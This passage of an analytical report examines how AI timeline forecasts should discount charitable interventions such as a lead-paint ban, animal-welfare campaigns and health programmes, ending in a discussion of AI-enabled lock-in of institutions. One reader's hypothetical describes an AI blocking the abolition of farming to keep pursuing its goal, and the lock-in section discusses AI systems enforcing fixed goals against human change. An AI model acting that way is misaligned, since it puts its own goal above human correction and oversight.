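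If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75 per cent chance of being true, the conclusion would have a 0.56 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, it would have a 0.00038 per cent chance. For the five premises about the fall in risk, the corresponding figures are 24 per cent and 3 per cent. Bernard warns against taking such figures literally, because multiplying many separate steps can make a reasonable claim look absurdly improbable. The premises are probably correlated, since an AI able to end the threat of engineered pandemics would also be better at stopping a misaligned AI. Some of the premises may also be unnecessary.

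A fall in risk can dominate the estimate even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the perilous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance that the risk stays at 20 per cent forever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about eight centuries (0.05 × 160 + 0.95 × 0.1), eighty times its value if the risk were certain never to fall. Thorstad's objections reduce the value of the work in proportion to how much they lower the probability of the fall, so they would have to make it extremely improbable to bring the value down to the simple model's figure.

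Part of the disagreement is about whether AI poses a one-time danger or a lasting one. A patient may have a one in five chance of dying in an operation but an ordinary life expectancy after surviving it. Nuclear weapons took a few years to invent, and the danger from them has lasted since 1945. If building the first very powerful AI is like the operation, the danger belongs in τ, and r2 for human survival could be low. If it is more like the invention of nuclear weapons, r2 could be higher than r1.

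Both could be true of the same event. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect AI that can do all economically valuable work to take over the most important decisions irreversibly. If the AI's goals conflict with ours, they think human extinction could follow immediately or come much later, through a risk that had built up unnoticed or after the AI gained some new ability. In such a world, AI control would have an exit rate near zero while the yearly danger to human life stayed high.

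A law like the paint ban could stay in force even if some of Bernard's premises failed. A dictator with obedient AI would violate Bernard's premise about bad intentions, yet could preserve a country's building code for as long as the regime lasted. But a peaceful and very safe society whose technology changed every few months might rewrite its laws far more often than today's governments do. With τ at 0.6 and the other inputs unchanged, the ban has 33 years of full effect if r2 stays at 2 per cent, about 258 if r2 falls to 0.2 per cent, and 11 if r2 rises to 20 per cent.

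## Using AI forecasts as the rate at which other work is cancelled

All those figures for the ban assume an arrival hazard of 10 per cent a year, which is a guess. The donor can replace it with published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. The simplest method is to set τ to 0, which counts only the years before advanced AI arrives.

### Converting a forecast into a value

A full forecast of a date is a cumulative distribution, F(t), the probability that the event happens within t years. The chance that the world is still waiting for the event in year t is 1 − F(t). Plotted over time, this is the survival curve. The donor multiplies each year's benefit by it, and also by the chance that no ordinary nullifying event has come first:

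EV = p × v1 × ∫ (1 − F(t)) × e^(−r1t) dt, from t = d onwards

Here d is the number of years before the benefits start. The same distribution also gives a yearly hazard. Between years t1 and t2, the average hazard is

h = ln[(1 − F(t1))/(1 − F(t2))]/(t2 − t1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, a forecast of 10 per cent by year 1 and 50 per cent by year 5 implies a hazard of about 15 per cent a year in between (ln(0.9/0.5)/4).

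Often the donor has only a median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The usual shortcut is to assume a constant hazard, which for a median m years away is ln 2/m, or about 0.693/m per year.

Suppose the lead-paint campaign needs five years to get a ban into force, and the usual 2 per cent yearly hazard to the ban's effect applies from today. The table gives the expected years of full effect with and without the five-year wait.

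| Forecast for AI | Arrival hazard | Benefits start now | Benefits start in year 5 | Lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 50 | 45.2 | 10% |
| Median in 23 years | 3.0% | 19.9 | 15.5 | 22% |
| Median in 6 years | 11.6% | 7.4 | 3.7 | 49% |

At 20 units for each year of full effect, the delayed grant is worth about 900 units with no AI, 310 with the 23-year median and 75 with the 6-year median. The five-year wait barely reduces the grant's value with no AI, but halves it with the 6-year median.

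### What the latest forecasts predict

The two medians in the table correspond roughly to real forecasts. The later one comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in spring 2026. According to the Korean blogger Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), the survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of human experts on 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

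Forecasters on the website Metaculus predict when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the Metaculus criteria, which require one unified system that can pass several tests. For example, it must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which human judges ask hard questions to try to tell the AI from a person.

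The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts stages in the automation of AI research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) covers two later stages. With a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" could automate all white-collar work.

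| Forecast | Event | Result | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI, as defined above | Experts' median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | A system that passes the tests | Median between November 2030 and October 2032, depending on the copy of the question list | None |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Three medians: November 2027, January 2029, January 2030 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
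| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The AI Futures Project's events all take place inside AI companies, so none of them is the transformation of society. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi distinguishes the date when a system gains certain abilities, the date when it affects the physical world, and a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The paint donor needs something close to the second date, when AI changes how people build houses and make laws.

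The gap between the forecast event and the event that ends an intervention's effect can matter more than the choice of forecast. If the median time to AI's arrival is six years, but AI takes another ten years to make the ban irrelevant, the delayed grant provides 10.3 years of full effect instead of 3.7. People who expect AI to spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, would add a longer lag. The forecast event could also come second, since AI might transform construction without being able to pass a Turing test.

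### Errors from using only the median

A median alone does not show how late the event might be. In August, Lifland's own forecast for the Automated Coder gave a 10 per cent chance by June 2027, a 50 per cent chance by January 2030 and a 90 per cent chance by October 2070. These figures imply a hazard of about 13 per cent a year until June 2027, 23 per cent a year from then until January 2030 and 4 per cent a year after that. The shortcut turns his median into a constant hazard of 20 per cent a year, which would put the 90 per cent point in late 2037, about 33 years earlier than in his forecast.

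If the Automated Coder cancelled the ban's effect at once, the delayed grant would have 1.5 years of full effect under the shortcut, but six to seven under Lifland's three percentiles, depending on how one draws the curve between them. His median date falls before the ban comes into force in year 5, so all of the grant's value comes from worlds in which the Automated Coder arrives later than that median.

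A Metaculus forecast is lopsided in the same way. In early 2025, the answers to *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030, and the middle half ran from October 2026 to April 2038. The upper quartile was therefore eight years after the median, while the lower quartile was only three and a half years before it. Forecasters also put a 1.7 per cent chance on a date after 2199.

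A constant hazard also poorly describes a forecast concentrated around one date. If AI were certain to arrive in exactly six years, a ban that came into force in year 5 would have 0.9 years of full effect, rather than the 3.7 implied by a constant hazard. A project that delivered all its benefits in year 2 would be certain to finish in time, but under a constant hazard it would have a 21 per cent chance of being too late. For someone with such a forecast, using a constant hazard therefore overstates the risk to fast projects and understates the risk to slow ones.

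Some forecasts are also conditional. The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave only an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that it exists. The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore about 40 per cent, not 50. If AI never arrives in the remaining fifth of cases, the delayed grant has an expected 0.8 × 15.5 + 0.2 × 45.2, or about 21.5, years of full effect. Treating 2050 as an unconditional median gives only 15.5.

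The AI Futures forecasts need a similar correction because they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The middle of their range for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 is 50 per cent. If there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown that would rule this out, and that chance doesn't depend on how fast AI is moving, the forecast falls to 35 per cent. However, governments and companies are more likely to intervene when progress is alarming. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 50 per cent in cases where AI would otherwise reach this level before 2028, and 10 per cent in the rest. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 30 per cent, but the forecast falls to 25 per cent.

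### How much the forecasts change

In February 2025, Metaculus's median forecast put the first general AI system about five years away. By October, the median on the same question was June 2033, nearly eight years away (Metaculus, 2020). With the shortcut, the estimate for the delayed grant would have risen from 3.0 to 5.2 years of full effect in those eight months, although nothing about paint or the country had changed.

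The AI Futures Project's forecasts have reversed direction too. At the end of 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By November 2026, Lifland had moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The main reason was METR's report on the pace at Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI now speeds up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent.

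Zvi agrees that the forecasts should move earlier, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as their baseline scenario.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies generally overestimated it, and only slightly. This gives some reason to distrust late forecasts such as the panel's 2050, though 18 months of progress is a short test for a forecast that covers decades.

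Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, presents evidence on the other side by comparing forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. His evidence is more relevant to the donor than benchmark scores, because a paint ban stops mattering only when AI changes work outside the laboratory.

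A donor who can't choose between forecasts should average the resulting values, not the hazards, as with an uncertain nullification rate. If the 23-year and 6-year medians get equal weight, the delayed grant has (15.5 + 3.7)/2, or 9.6 years of full effect. Averaging the two hazards first would give 6.8 years.

### Animal welfare: which work pays off in time

Animal advocates have applied this reasoning more explicitly than most donors. In 2025, AI writers advising an animal-welfare group recommended reducing the estimated impact of ordinary campaigns by roughly 10 per cent for each year they take, to account for the chance that AI makes them obsolete. They also offered a cruder rule: ignore any impact more than ten years away.

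The advisers show the effect on an existing estimate for the group's Polish branch. That estimate assumed that companies' welfare commitments would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. The advisers' alternative, which they call oversimplified, has a median of nine. If both curves had constant hazards, the rate at which commitments stop being relevant would rise from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent a year, and the difference would correspond to a median of about 12 years until transformative AI. The advisers spent two or three days on the review and regard its conclusions as tentative. One reader with a 20-year median for the full automation of remote work thought 3 per cent a year was enough.

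The ten-year rule and the 10 per cent rate both give ten years of effect for a benefit that starts at once and would otherwise last forever, but they differ for benefits that start later. A benefit that starts in year 8 gets two years under the rule and 4.5 under the rate. One that starts in year 12 gets none under the rule and three under the rate. The rule makes sense only for someone who is nearly sure that AI will arrive around year 10.

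How soon a project takes effect therefore becomes important. In *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?*, Hazo considers how soon each of the main kinds of animal advocacy could help an animal. American beef cattle are 18 to 22 months old at slaughter, so farmers have already bred most of the cattle that people will eat over that period. A fall in demand today lowers prices before it reduces the number of cattle.

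The promises that campaigns win from companies vary widely in how long they take to carry out. Egg producers need months or years to go cage-free because they have to refit large buildings or construct new ones. Switching to slower-growing chickens takes longer because breeders must raise great-grandparent, grandparent and parent flocks before they can increase supply. A reader who works on such campaigns replied that breeders have already built up some of this stock, so expansion now takes one or two years.

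Equipment can take effect much sooner. A slaughterhouse can use a new stunning machine as soon as it is installed. Each machine affects many animals because a few slaughterhouses serve many farms. The Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity that gives stunners to shrimp producers, has told evaluators that a machine is usually running within six to eight months of an agreement.

The table applies the two medians to some of these delays. It assumes a constant hazard and leaves out every other reason the work might fail.

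| Work | Delay before animals benefit | No AI by then (23-year median) | No AI by then (6-year median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp stunners | 7 months | 98% | 93% |
| Slower-growing chickens | 18 months | 96% | 84% |
| Lower demand for beef | 20 months | 95% | 82% |
| New law with a long phase-in (illustration) | 5 years | 86% | 56% |
| Research that pays off much later (illustration) | 15 years | 64% | 18% |

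The values in the first three rows are close even with the early median, so the delay alone gives little reason to choose stunners over slower-growing chickens. Differences in the number of animals helped or how much they benefit could easily outweigh the delay. The forecasts matter much more for the last two rows. Hazo is also pessimistic about cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells and sell only in tiny quantities so far.

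Readers of Hazo's post disagreed about whether delaying the construction of a farm becomes more valuable when AI is close. The delay prevents the same years of farming whether farming becomes obsolete in 10 years or 20, but its value relative to slower work changes. Sparing four animals a year indefinitely saves more animals than sparing five a year for ten years if farming has 20 years left (80 against 50), but fewer if it has only ten (40 against 50).

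According to a later reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI favours faster projects but probably doesn't settle the question. The reasoning is that few people put the chance of a largely unchanged world in ten years below 10 per cent, so a long-term project with five times the expected value of a short-term one would still be the better choice. At exactly 10 per cent, the long-term project would need ten times the value to match the short-term one, if the short-term project is certain to pay off before any change. But the principle holds, and the multiple needed falls quickly as the chance of an unchanged world rises.

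According to the reply, long projects were already fragile before AI. Research on wild animals may need 15 years or more of steady funding, stable politics and human influence over nature, and the small yearly chance of losing any one of these adds up. AI therefore raises a discount rate that was already above zero. The reply estimates that AI improves the case for short-term work relative to medium-term work by a factor of three or four. For a project that pays off in 15 years, that factor corresponds to a median of roughly seven and a half to nine and a half years until AI cancels its effects. The reply assumes that AI is less than 90 per cent likely to change everything relevant to animal welfare within 20 years, and its argument mostly fails for anyone who thinks the chance is higher.

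### Global health: lives now and incomes later

In global health, even a single charity's benefits can arrive at different times. A bed net protects a child within months, so the chance that AI arrives first is small under any of these forecasts. The income gains from better childhood health come decades later, so AI is more likely to arrive before them.

For an eight-year-old who will work from 18 to 58, the gains fall between years 10 and 50. With only GiveWell's 1.4 per cent discount for unforeseen changes, the 40 working years would count as about 27. Adding the hazard of transformative AI arriving would reduce that to 12 if the median forecast is 23 years away, and to 2.1 if it is 6 years away. These figures ignore the rest of GiveWell's 4 per cent discount rate.

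GiveWell's 1.4 per cent may already include some of the risk from AI, but the overlap can't be large. Even if the whole 1.4 per cent were for transformative AI, it would imply a median arrival about 50 years away, so a donor who expects AI much sooner still has to add most of the arrival hazard.

Complete cancellation is also too strong an assumption for disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid.

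On those paths, deaths fall by an average of about 1.5 per cent a year over the 27 years with slow progress and 6 per cent with rapid progress. A programme that prevents a fixed share of deaths would therefore lose value about 4.4 percentage points a year faster in the rapid case. That is close to the annual hazard implied by a 16-year median, but the loss is gradual, and in 2050 there would still be half a million deaths a year to prevent. The comparison is rough because the experts were describing two kinds of future and did not necessarily attribute the whole difference to AI.

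### Planning for slow AI

If a forecast includes a long tail of late or no AGI, much of the value of slow work comes from those cases. Under the panel's unconditional forecast, 9 of the delayed grant's 21.5 years of effect, or 42 per cent, come from the fifth of cases without AGI this century. A donor can therefore fund the paint ban as a deliberate bet on slow AI. Hazo raises the same possibility for the animal movement as a whole. A donor making this bet should judge how well a project would do if AI were late, then multiply by the chance of that.

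However, AI might be late because a great war had set science back, and the same war could undo the ban. If the yearly rate of ordinary nullifying events were 10 per cent instead of 2 in the fifth of cases without AGI, those cases would contribute only 1.2 years of effect, and the total would fall from 21.5 years to 13.6.

Zvi rejects any plan that needs AI to stay short of superintelligence through 2027, and any plan that fails if the crucial events come later. He is writing about AI safety, but the same advice would suit a charity tempted to spend everything on projects that finish within two years.

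For large funders, keeping an option open can be worth more than the expected value of the work it preserves. The reply on animal welfare gives the example of research on wild animals. If funders abandoned the field and AI progress then turned out to be slow, the researchers would have left and the field would need rebuilding. A small grant to keep it going may therefore be worthwhile even if there is only a 10 per cent chance that its methods stay relevant for 20 years. The reply also warns against double counting. If the funder's estimate already counts the field's value under slow AI progress, the option adds only the benefit of deciding later with better information.

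Saving the money is another way to keep options open. One reader of the advisers' review suggested that people who care about animals and expect AGI within ten years invest now and give once the world after AGI is easier to understand. Hazo advises against this because almost any project becomes hard to predict after the transition. The reply on animal welfare adds that it would take time to find new methods that work, and that donors would make many mistakes meanwhile. With a six-year median forecast, each year of waiting to fund the paint campaign carries an 11 per cent chance that AI arrives before the grant has done anything.

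## Effects that survive in part

In those estimates, τ is 0, so every benefit stops on the day AI arrives. A transition might instead preserve part of an effect. The lead-paint law, for example, could survive in the cities and lapse elsewhere, or stay in force with only a third of its inspectors.

In Tarsney's model, nothing depends on the earlier state after a nullifying event, so effects cannot survive in part. Real reversals are often incomplete. Eckerström Liedholm (2019), in *Persistence and reversibility*, a report for the charity Wild Animal Initiative, gives the example of people who dam a river to create wetland, decide that it was a mistake and remove the dam. Ninety-five per cent of the flooded land drains at once. The rest remains as ponds on low ground, and digging canals to drain them might cost more than it is worth.

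### The same average with different consequences

Suppose the ban prevents 100 units of harm a year just before the transition. One possible transition is certain to reduce this to 30 units. Another has a 30 per cent chance of leaving all 100 and a 70 per cent chance of leaving none. The expected value is 30 units in both cases. If every unit of harm prevented counts equally, the donor can use a τ of 0.3 in the formula for either transition, reading τ as the share of the expected difference that remains.

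The cases lead to different outcomes when an effect needs a minimum size to work. Suppose the ban depends on a coalition of 100 local groups, which can defeat a repeal only if at least half of them are still active. If exactly 30 survive, the repeal is certain to pass. If there is a 30 per cent chance that all 100 survive and a 70 per cent chance that none do, the law has a 30 per cent chance of surviving. The comparison reverses if 25 groups are enough, because the law is then safe with 30 groups but still has a 70 per cent chance of being repealed in the second case.

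Which case applies depends on whether the groups' chances of survival are independent. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance, about 30 of the 100 will survive, and the chance that 50 or more do is below one in 10,000. If a single event determines the outcome for all of them, such as a new regime outlawing campaigning, either the whole coalition survives or none of it does.

Attitudes to risk also matter. A donor who values outcomes by their square root, a common way to represent risk aversion, scores the certain 30 units at about 5.5 and the gamble at 3 (0.3 × 10). That donor would be indifferent between the gamble and a certain 9 units. It is not obvious that anyone should value charity this way, since the thirtieth child protected from lead matters as much as the first.

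All-or-nothing survival has an advantage over partial survival for a donor who can act again later. Suppose that after the transition a second grant, costing the equivalent of 40 units, would double whatever remains of the effect. If 30 units remain, the grant isn't worth making. If there is instead a 30 per cent chance that all 100 units survive, the donor can wait and make the grant only if the ban survived, gaining 100 units for 40. This adds 0.3 × 60 = 18 units to the expected value, raising it from 30 to 48. This works only if the donor can tell how much of the effect survived. A repeal is public, but a fall in enforcement to 30 per cent is hard to distinguish from a fall to 20 without testing children's blood.

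### Effects that fade

An effect can also shrink a little every year without any event cancelling it. If a ban's effect shrinks by 2 per cent a year, about 37 per cent of it remains after fifty years. If there is instead a constant 2 per cent chance each year that an event cancels the effect, there is about a 37 per cent chance that all of it remains. Eckerström Liedholm points out that both assumptions produce the same exponential curve for the expected effect, and defines persistence as the effect's average lifetime, which is 50 years in both cases. The same report recommends this curve as a default because it requires the fewest assumptions when nothing is known about the real shape.

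The match again fails if there is a threshold. If the ban stops working once enforcement falls below half, a ban that fades by 2 per cent a year lasts about 35 years and delivers the equivalent of 25 years of full effect. A ban that ends in a single event still delivers 50 years of full effect on average.

Slow fading gives people time to step in, but Eckerström Liedholm does not count repeated repairs as persistence. Refilling a bird feeder every month for years produces many short effects, each with its own cost. Likewise, if a future donor has to renew an enforcement budget after the transition, that is a new grant, and the original donor can't take credit for it.

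Tarsney describes a stranger case in a footnote, in which an effect lasts although no state does. The quality of a society's moral values moves one step up or down a scale in each period, with equal probability. A reform that moves it from +2 to +3 raises its expected position by one step at every later date, but does nothing to keep it at +3 or above +2.

How long the reform's effect lasts depends on how it is measured. If S is "the society is above zero", the reform raises the chance of S by about 8 percentage points after 100 periods and by less than 1 point after 10,000 (calculated from Tarsney's set-up). By that measure the effect fades, but the average difference is still exactly one step. If AI froze every society where it stood, that average difference would become permanent. The average difference stays constant only if the scale has no ends. If there is a limit to how bad or how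 good values can get, the effect of where the society started gradually disappears.

### Splitting an intervention into parts

Partial survival is often uneven, since one grant can have several effects and some may survive better than others. Suppose the paint campaign produces the ban, a group of trained inspectors, and a court ruling that the state must protect children from poisons. The figures in the table are invented. "Later value" is how much each unit of effect is worth after the transition, compared with before.

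| Part | Share of the effect before AI | τ | Later value | Value carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inspectors | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Court ruling | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 5.00 |
| Whole grant | 1.0 | 0.06 (average) | 10.9 (average) | 5.01 |

The ruling has a high later value because an AI-run government might apply it to thousands of new materials. A donor who multiplied the two averages would get 0.06 × 10.9, or about 0.65, which is about 13 per cent of the right answer. This estimate is too low because the part most likely to survive is also the part worth most afterwards.

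The averages can also overstate how much carries over. If each unit of the ruling's effect were worth a hundredth as much after the transition, the grant would carry over about 0.01, while the averages would give 0.05. This may be the more common pattern for laws. People have little reason to repeal a rule that no longer burdens anyone, so a lead-paint ban is most likely to stay in force in a world where builders no longer want lead paint.

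Tarsney's model counts only a project's most important effect. For example, if research on AI safety raised both the chance that civilisation survives and the quality of life if it does, he would count only the larger gain. The table partly supports this approach, since the ruling accounts for nearly all the value carried over. But the ruling is the smallest part of the grant before the transition, so a donor who ranked the parts by their present importance would choose the ban.

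Splitting also invites wishful thinking, because a donor can imagine that some small part of almost any grant will become hugely valuable later. In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka and Ben_West (2025) reject a similar argument, that teaching today's AI models to oppose factory farming is worth trying because, although it is unlikely to affect the distant future, there might be so many farms then. They reply that the effects of such work on a transformed world could almost as easily be bad. If the ruling's τ were equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, its expected contribution would be zero, and the grant would carry over only the inspectors' 0.01.

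### Uneven losses in animal advocacy

Animal advocates have begun to make this kind of breakdown. *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses in detail what AI might change in five kinds of campaign. It doesn't estimate probabilities, and sorting its points into two columns is this report's interpretation.

| Kind of work | More exposed to AI | More likely to carry over |
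|---|---|---|
| Welfare campaigns aimed at companies | Cage-free promises, if companies claim that AI monitoring of animals makes them unnecessary | Skill in holding companies to promises, with AI checking farm footage |
| Lobbying governments | Mass letter-writing, once officials receive floods of AI-written messages | Personal trust between advocates and politicians |
| Plant-based menus in institutions | Appeals to health or climate, if AI finds ways to meet those goals that don't help animals | Experience and contacts, ready for when plant-based food is as cheap and tasty as meat |
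| Building networks of advocates | Coordination by people, if AI agents can plan campaigns | Shared knowledge that AI could draw on |
| Research | Theory and computer models, which AI may soon produce quickly | Physical measurements of wild animals, which AI will take longer to automate |

Using one τ for a whole field, such as research, would mislead. A model of insect populations published in 2027 may be correct and still make no difference by 2037, because AI would have produced it anyway. Field measurements from the same years could remain useful for longer. One commenter suggests treating work that seems unlikely to change through an AI transition as a separate class.

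A single promise can also fare differently in different futures. In reply to Lizka and Ben_West, the commenter Lewis Bollard listed six ways the world might look in 2050 and asked whether McDonald's promise to buy cage-free eggs would still matter in each:

- No physical humans remain.
- People eat entirely different food.
- People eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's.
- Everything changes, but McDonald's survives.
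- Advanced AI turns out to be more like the internet.
- Advanced AI never arrives.

Bollard thought the promise would lapse in the first three futures but might well hold in the others, and those others seemed to him too likely for τ to be about zero. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, put about 65 per cent on the first future, 15 per cent on different food and 15 per cent on no advanced AI, leaving about 5 per cent for the rest.

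Once AI arrives, Dickens's τ for the promise is close to zero. His figures seem to give the promise at least a 15 per cent chance of lasting because they include a 15 per cent chance that no transition happens. A forecast of AI's arrival already includes that chance, so a donor who used 0.15 for τ would count the no-AI cases twice.

Even if McDonald's survives, its promise to use cage-free eggs may not help much. Ben West noted that companies have felt justified in dropping such promises after a 40 per cent rise in egg prices, and an upheaval of the whole economy would give them a better excuse. The commenter Michael St Jules added that customers might be so rich that they would pay for cage-free eggs anyway, in which case the promise would still stand but τ would be near 0.

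### The American founders

The clearest proposed example of values surviving the transition is Forethought's suggestion that AI-enforced institutions could preserve the liberal values of the American founders. Forethought presents this as a possibility and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

Forethought's essay describes how the dominant power might enforce the constitution. That power would train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, and would store copies of the AI in several places. It would also design police and military robots to obey the constitution. As later AI systems learned and changed, it would reload the original AI to check whether they had drifted from the constitution's intended meaning.

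An AI built in 2035 would preserve the American founders' ideas as people understood them in 2035 rather than in 1787. The founders' constitution also protected slavery, which the country abolished in 1865, and that part of their influence would not return. Their influence would have faded unevenly for about 250 years before AI preserved what remained.

To illustrate τ, let S be "powerful institutions protect individual liberty", and suppose that the United States has an even chance of leading. Suppose also that if it leads, AI-enforced institutions protect liberty with a probability of 60 per cent given its liberal tradition and 20 per cent without it, and that if another country leads, the American tradition makes no difference. Then τ is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2. Including any part the constitution played in making the country powerful enough to compete would raise this figure.

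The example looks stronger in hindsight, because most constitutions left nothing that a future AI could enforce. A donor in 1787 choosing one to fund would have had little way of knowing which would last, and a donor today has the same problem. Still, the example suggests that broad principles are more likely to last than details, which for the paint campaign favours the court ruling over the ban.

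### When the surviving part does harm

A grant can have a positive average τ and still do harm overall. Suppose 90 per cent of its effect has a τ of 0.1, and the other 10 per cent has a τ of −0.5 but is worth ten times as much per unit after the transition. The average τ is 0.04, but the value carried over is 0.09 − 0.5 = −0.41.

Lizka and Ben_West worry that efforts to give AI animal-friendly values could have this kind of effect. If animal farming would otherwise end because it became unprofitable, an AI with fixed ideas about the proper treatment of farm animals might keep farms going. One reader gave the example of an AI that is told to reduce the suffering of farmed animals and blocks the abolition of farming because abolition would leave it unable to pursue that goal. Dickens objected that a superintelligence able to misread its instructions so badly would almost certainly wipe out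 humanity anyway.

West gives an example of a rule that seems to protect animals but might harm them even if interpreted correctly. The Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth gives every being a right not to have its genetic structure modified in ways that threaten its healthy functioning. West thinks a permanent rule of this kind might stop people from altering farm animals to feel less pain.

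Eckerström Liedholm, facing similar uncertainty about wild animals, concludes that reversible projects are usually preferable because later generations will know more and can correct mistakes. The exception is if people's values get worse, because they could then undo good work just as easily. A high τ followed by a very stable order removes the chance to correct mistakes, so it is attractive only when the donor is confident that the effects are good.

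### What could be measured

Researchers already estimate something like τ on a small scale. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) uses a persistence parameter that runs from 0, if an effect disappears when the messages stop, to 1, if all of it remains. The paper estimates this parameter by relating outcomes after the campaign to outcomes during it. This method has much more statistical power than directly comparing the treated and untreated groups after the campaign, particularly when little of the effect is left.

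Such trials cover short periods. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether reflective conversations with an AI make people readier to accept that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, the gain after 14 days was 1.02 times the immediate gain, but the margin of error was wide enough that nearly half the effect could have been lost. The world around the participants also stayed the same, whereas τ concerns what survives when the world changes.

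Past upheavals are more relevant evidence. Suppose 30 countries had a certain law before a revolution or annexation and 18 of them had it ten years later, compared with 9 of 30 countries that started without it. The estimated τ is the difference between these shares, 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, but with so few cases the 95 per cent range runs from about 0.06 to 0.54. The countries that started with the law may also have been richer or better governed, and so more likely to have it ten years later anyway, which would make the estimate too high. Past upheavals also can't show what a law will be worth once machines do the work of government, because none of them involved that change.

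AI training offers more frequent tests because companies often replace their models. Lizka and Ben_West give two reasons why a change to today's models might persist: developers may keep using similar methods, and today's models produce much of the data that trains later ones. They also think a developer could easily drop the change to adopt a new method or please customers. Companies could alter one tendency in a model and check whether it appears in the next few generations. This would give a τ for one model replacement with the same company and customers, which is a much milder disruption than the AI transition.

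## What could still undo an AI-enabled lock-in

The part of an effect that survives the AI transition then fades at rate r2. For the lead-paint ban, r2 is the rate of repeal plus the rate of adoption. The argument that AI could bring both rates close to zero comes mainly from *AGI and Lock-in*. Finnveden and colleagues ask there whether people could build an institution that pursues a fixed goal for millions of years. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but they don't assume superintelligence.

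### Why past governments did not last

Finnveden and colleagues look at four causes of past instability and ask whether they would still operate.

The first is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because it lost a war. Foreign countries can also unsettle a state by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that this happened in the Soviet Union when party members saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat because it would have no foreign rivals.

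Leaders also die, and their successors want different things. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would hold power only four years longer. If that is right, ending ageing alone would do little to lower r2.

New technology can favour new values. Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would disappear once people had invented every major technology. It might disappear earlier if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help a rival overtake it.

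Finally, a rebellion could undo a lock-in. Some coups succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside, which loyal AI systems would not do. Other revolts succeed against the state's forces, but that becomes implausible if those forces are vastly stronger than the population.

Countries usually repeal paint laws in ordinary parliamentary sessions, not through any of the four, so a very stable regime lowers r2 for the ban only if the law is among the things the regime wants to preserve.

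### Keeping a goal unchanged

Writing preserves only a little of what people want. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about moral dilemmas that later technology created. An AI system could learn a group's aims in detail, discuss difficult cases with its members, and then judge new situations long after they had died.

The institution would store many copies of this system to protect it from copying errors. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupted before the next check. Most of the copies would then be corrupted about three times in 10,000 if there were three copies, and about once in two billion if there were eleven. If the copies are in many different places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

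Perfect storage doesn't prevent an AI from changing its goals as it learns. Human values seem to be mixed up with people's habits of thought, and new experiences can alter both. If AI is similar, Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- reset AI systems often to a state that the institution has tested thoroughly
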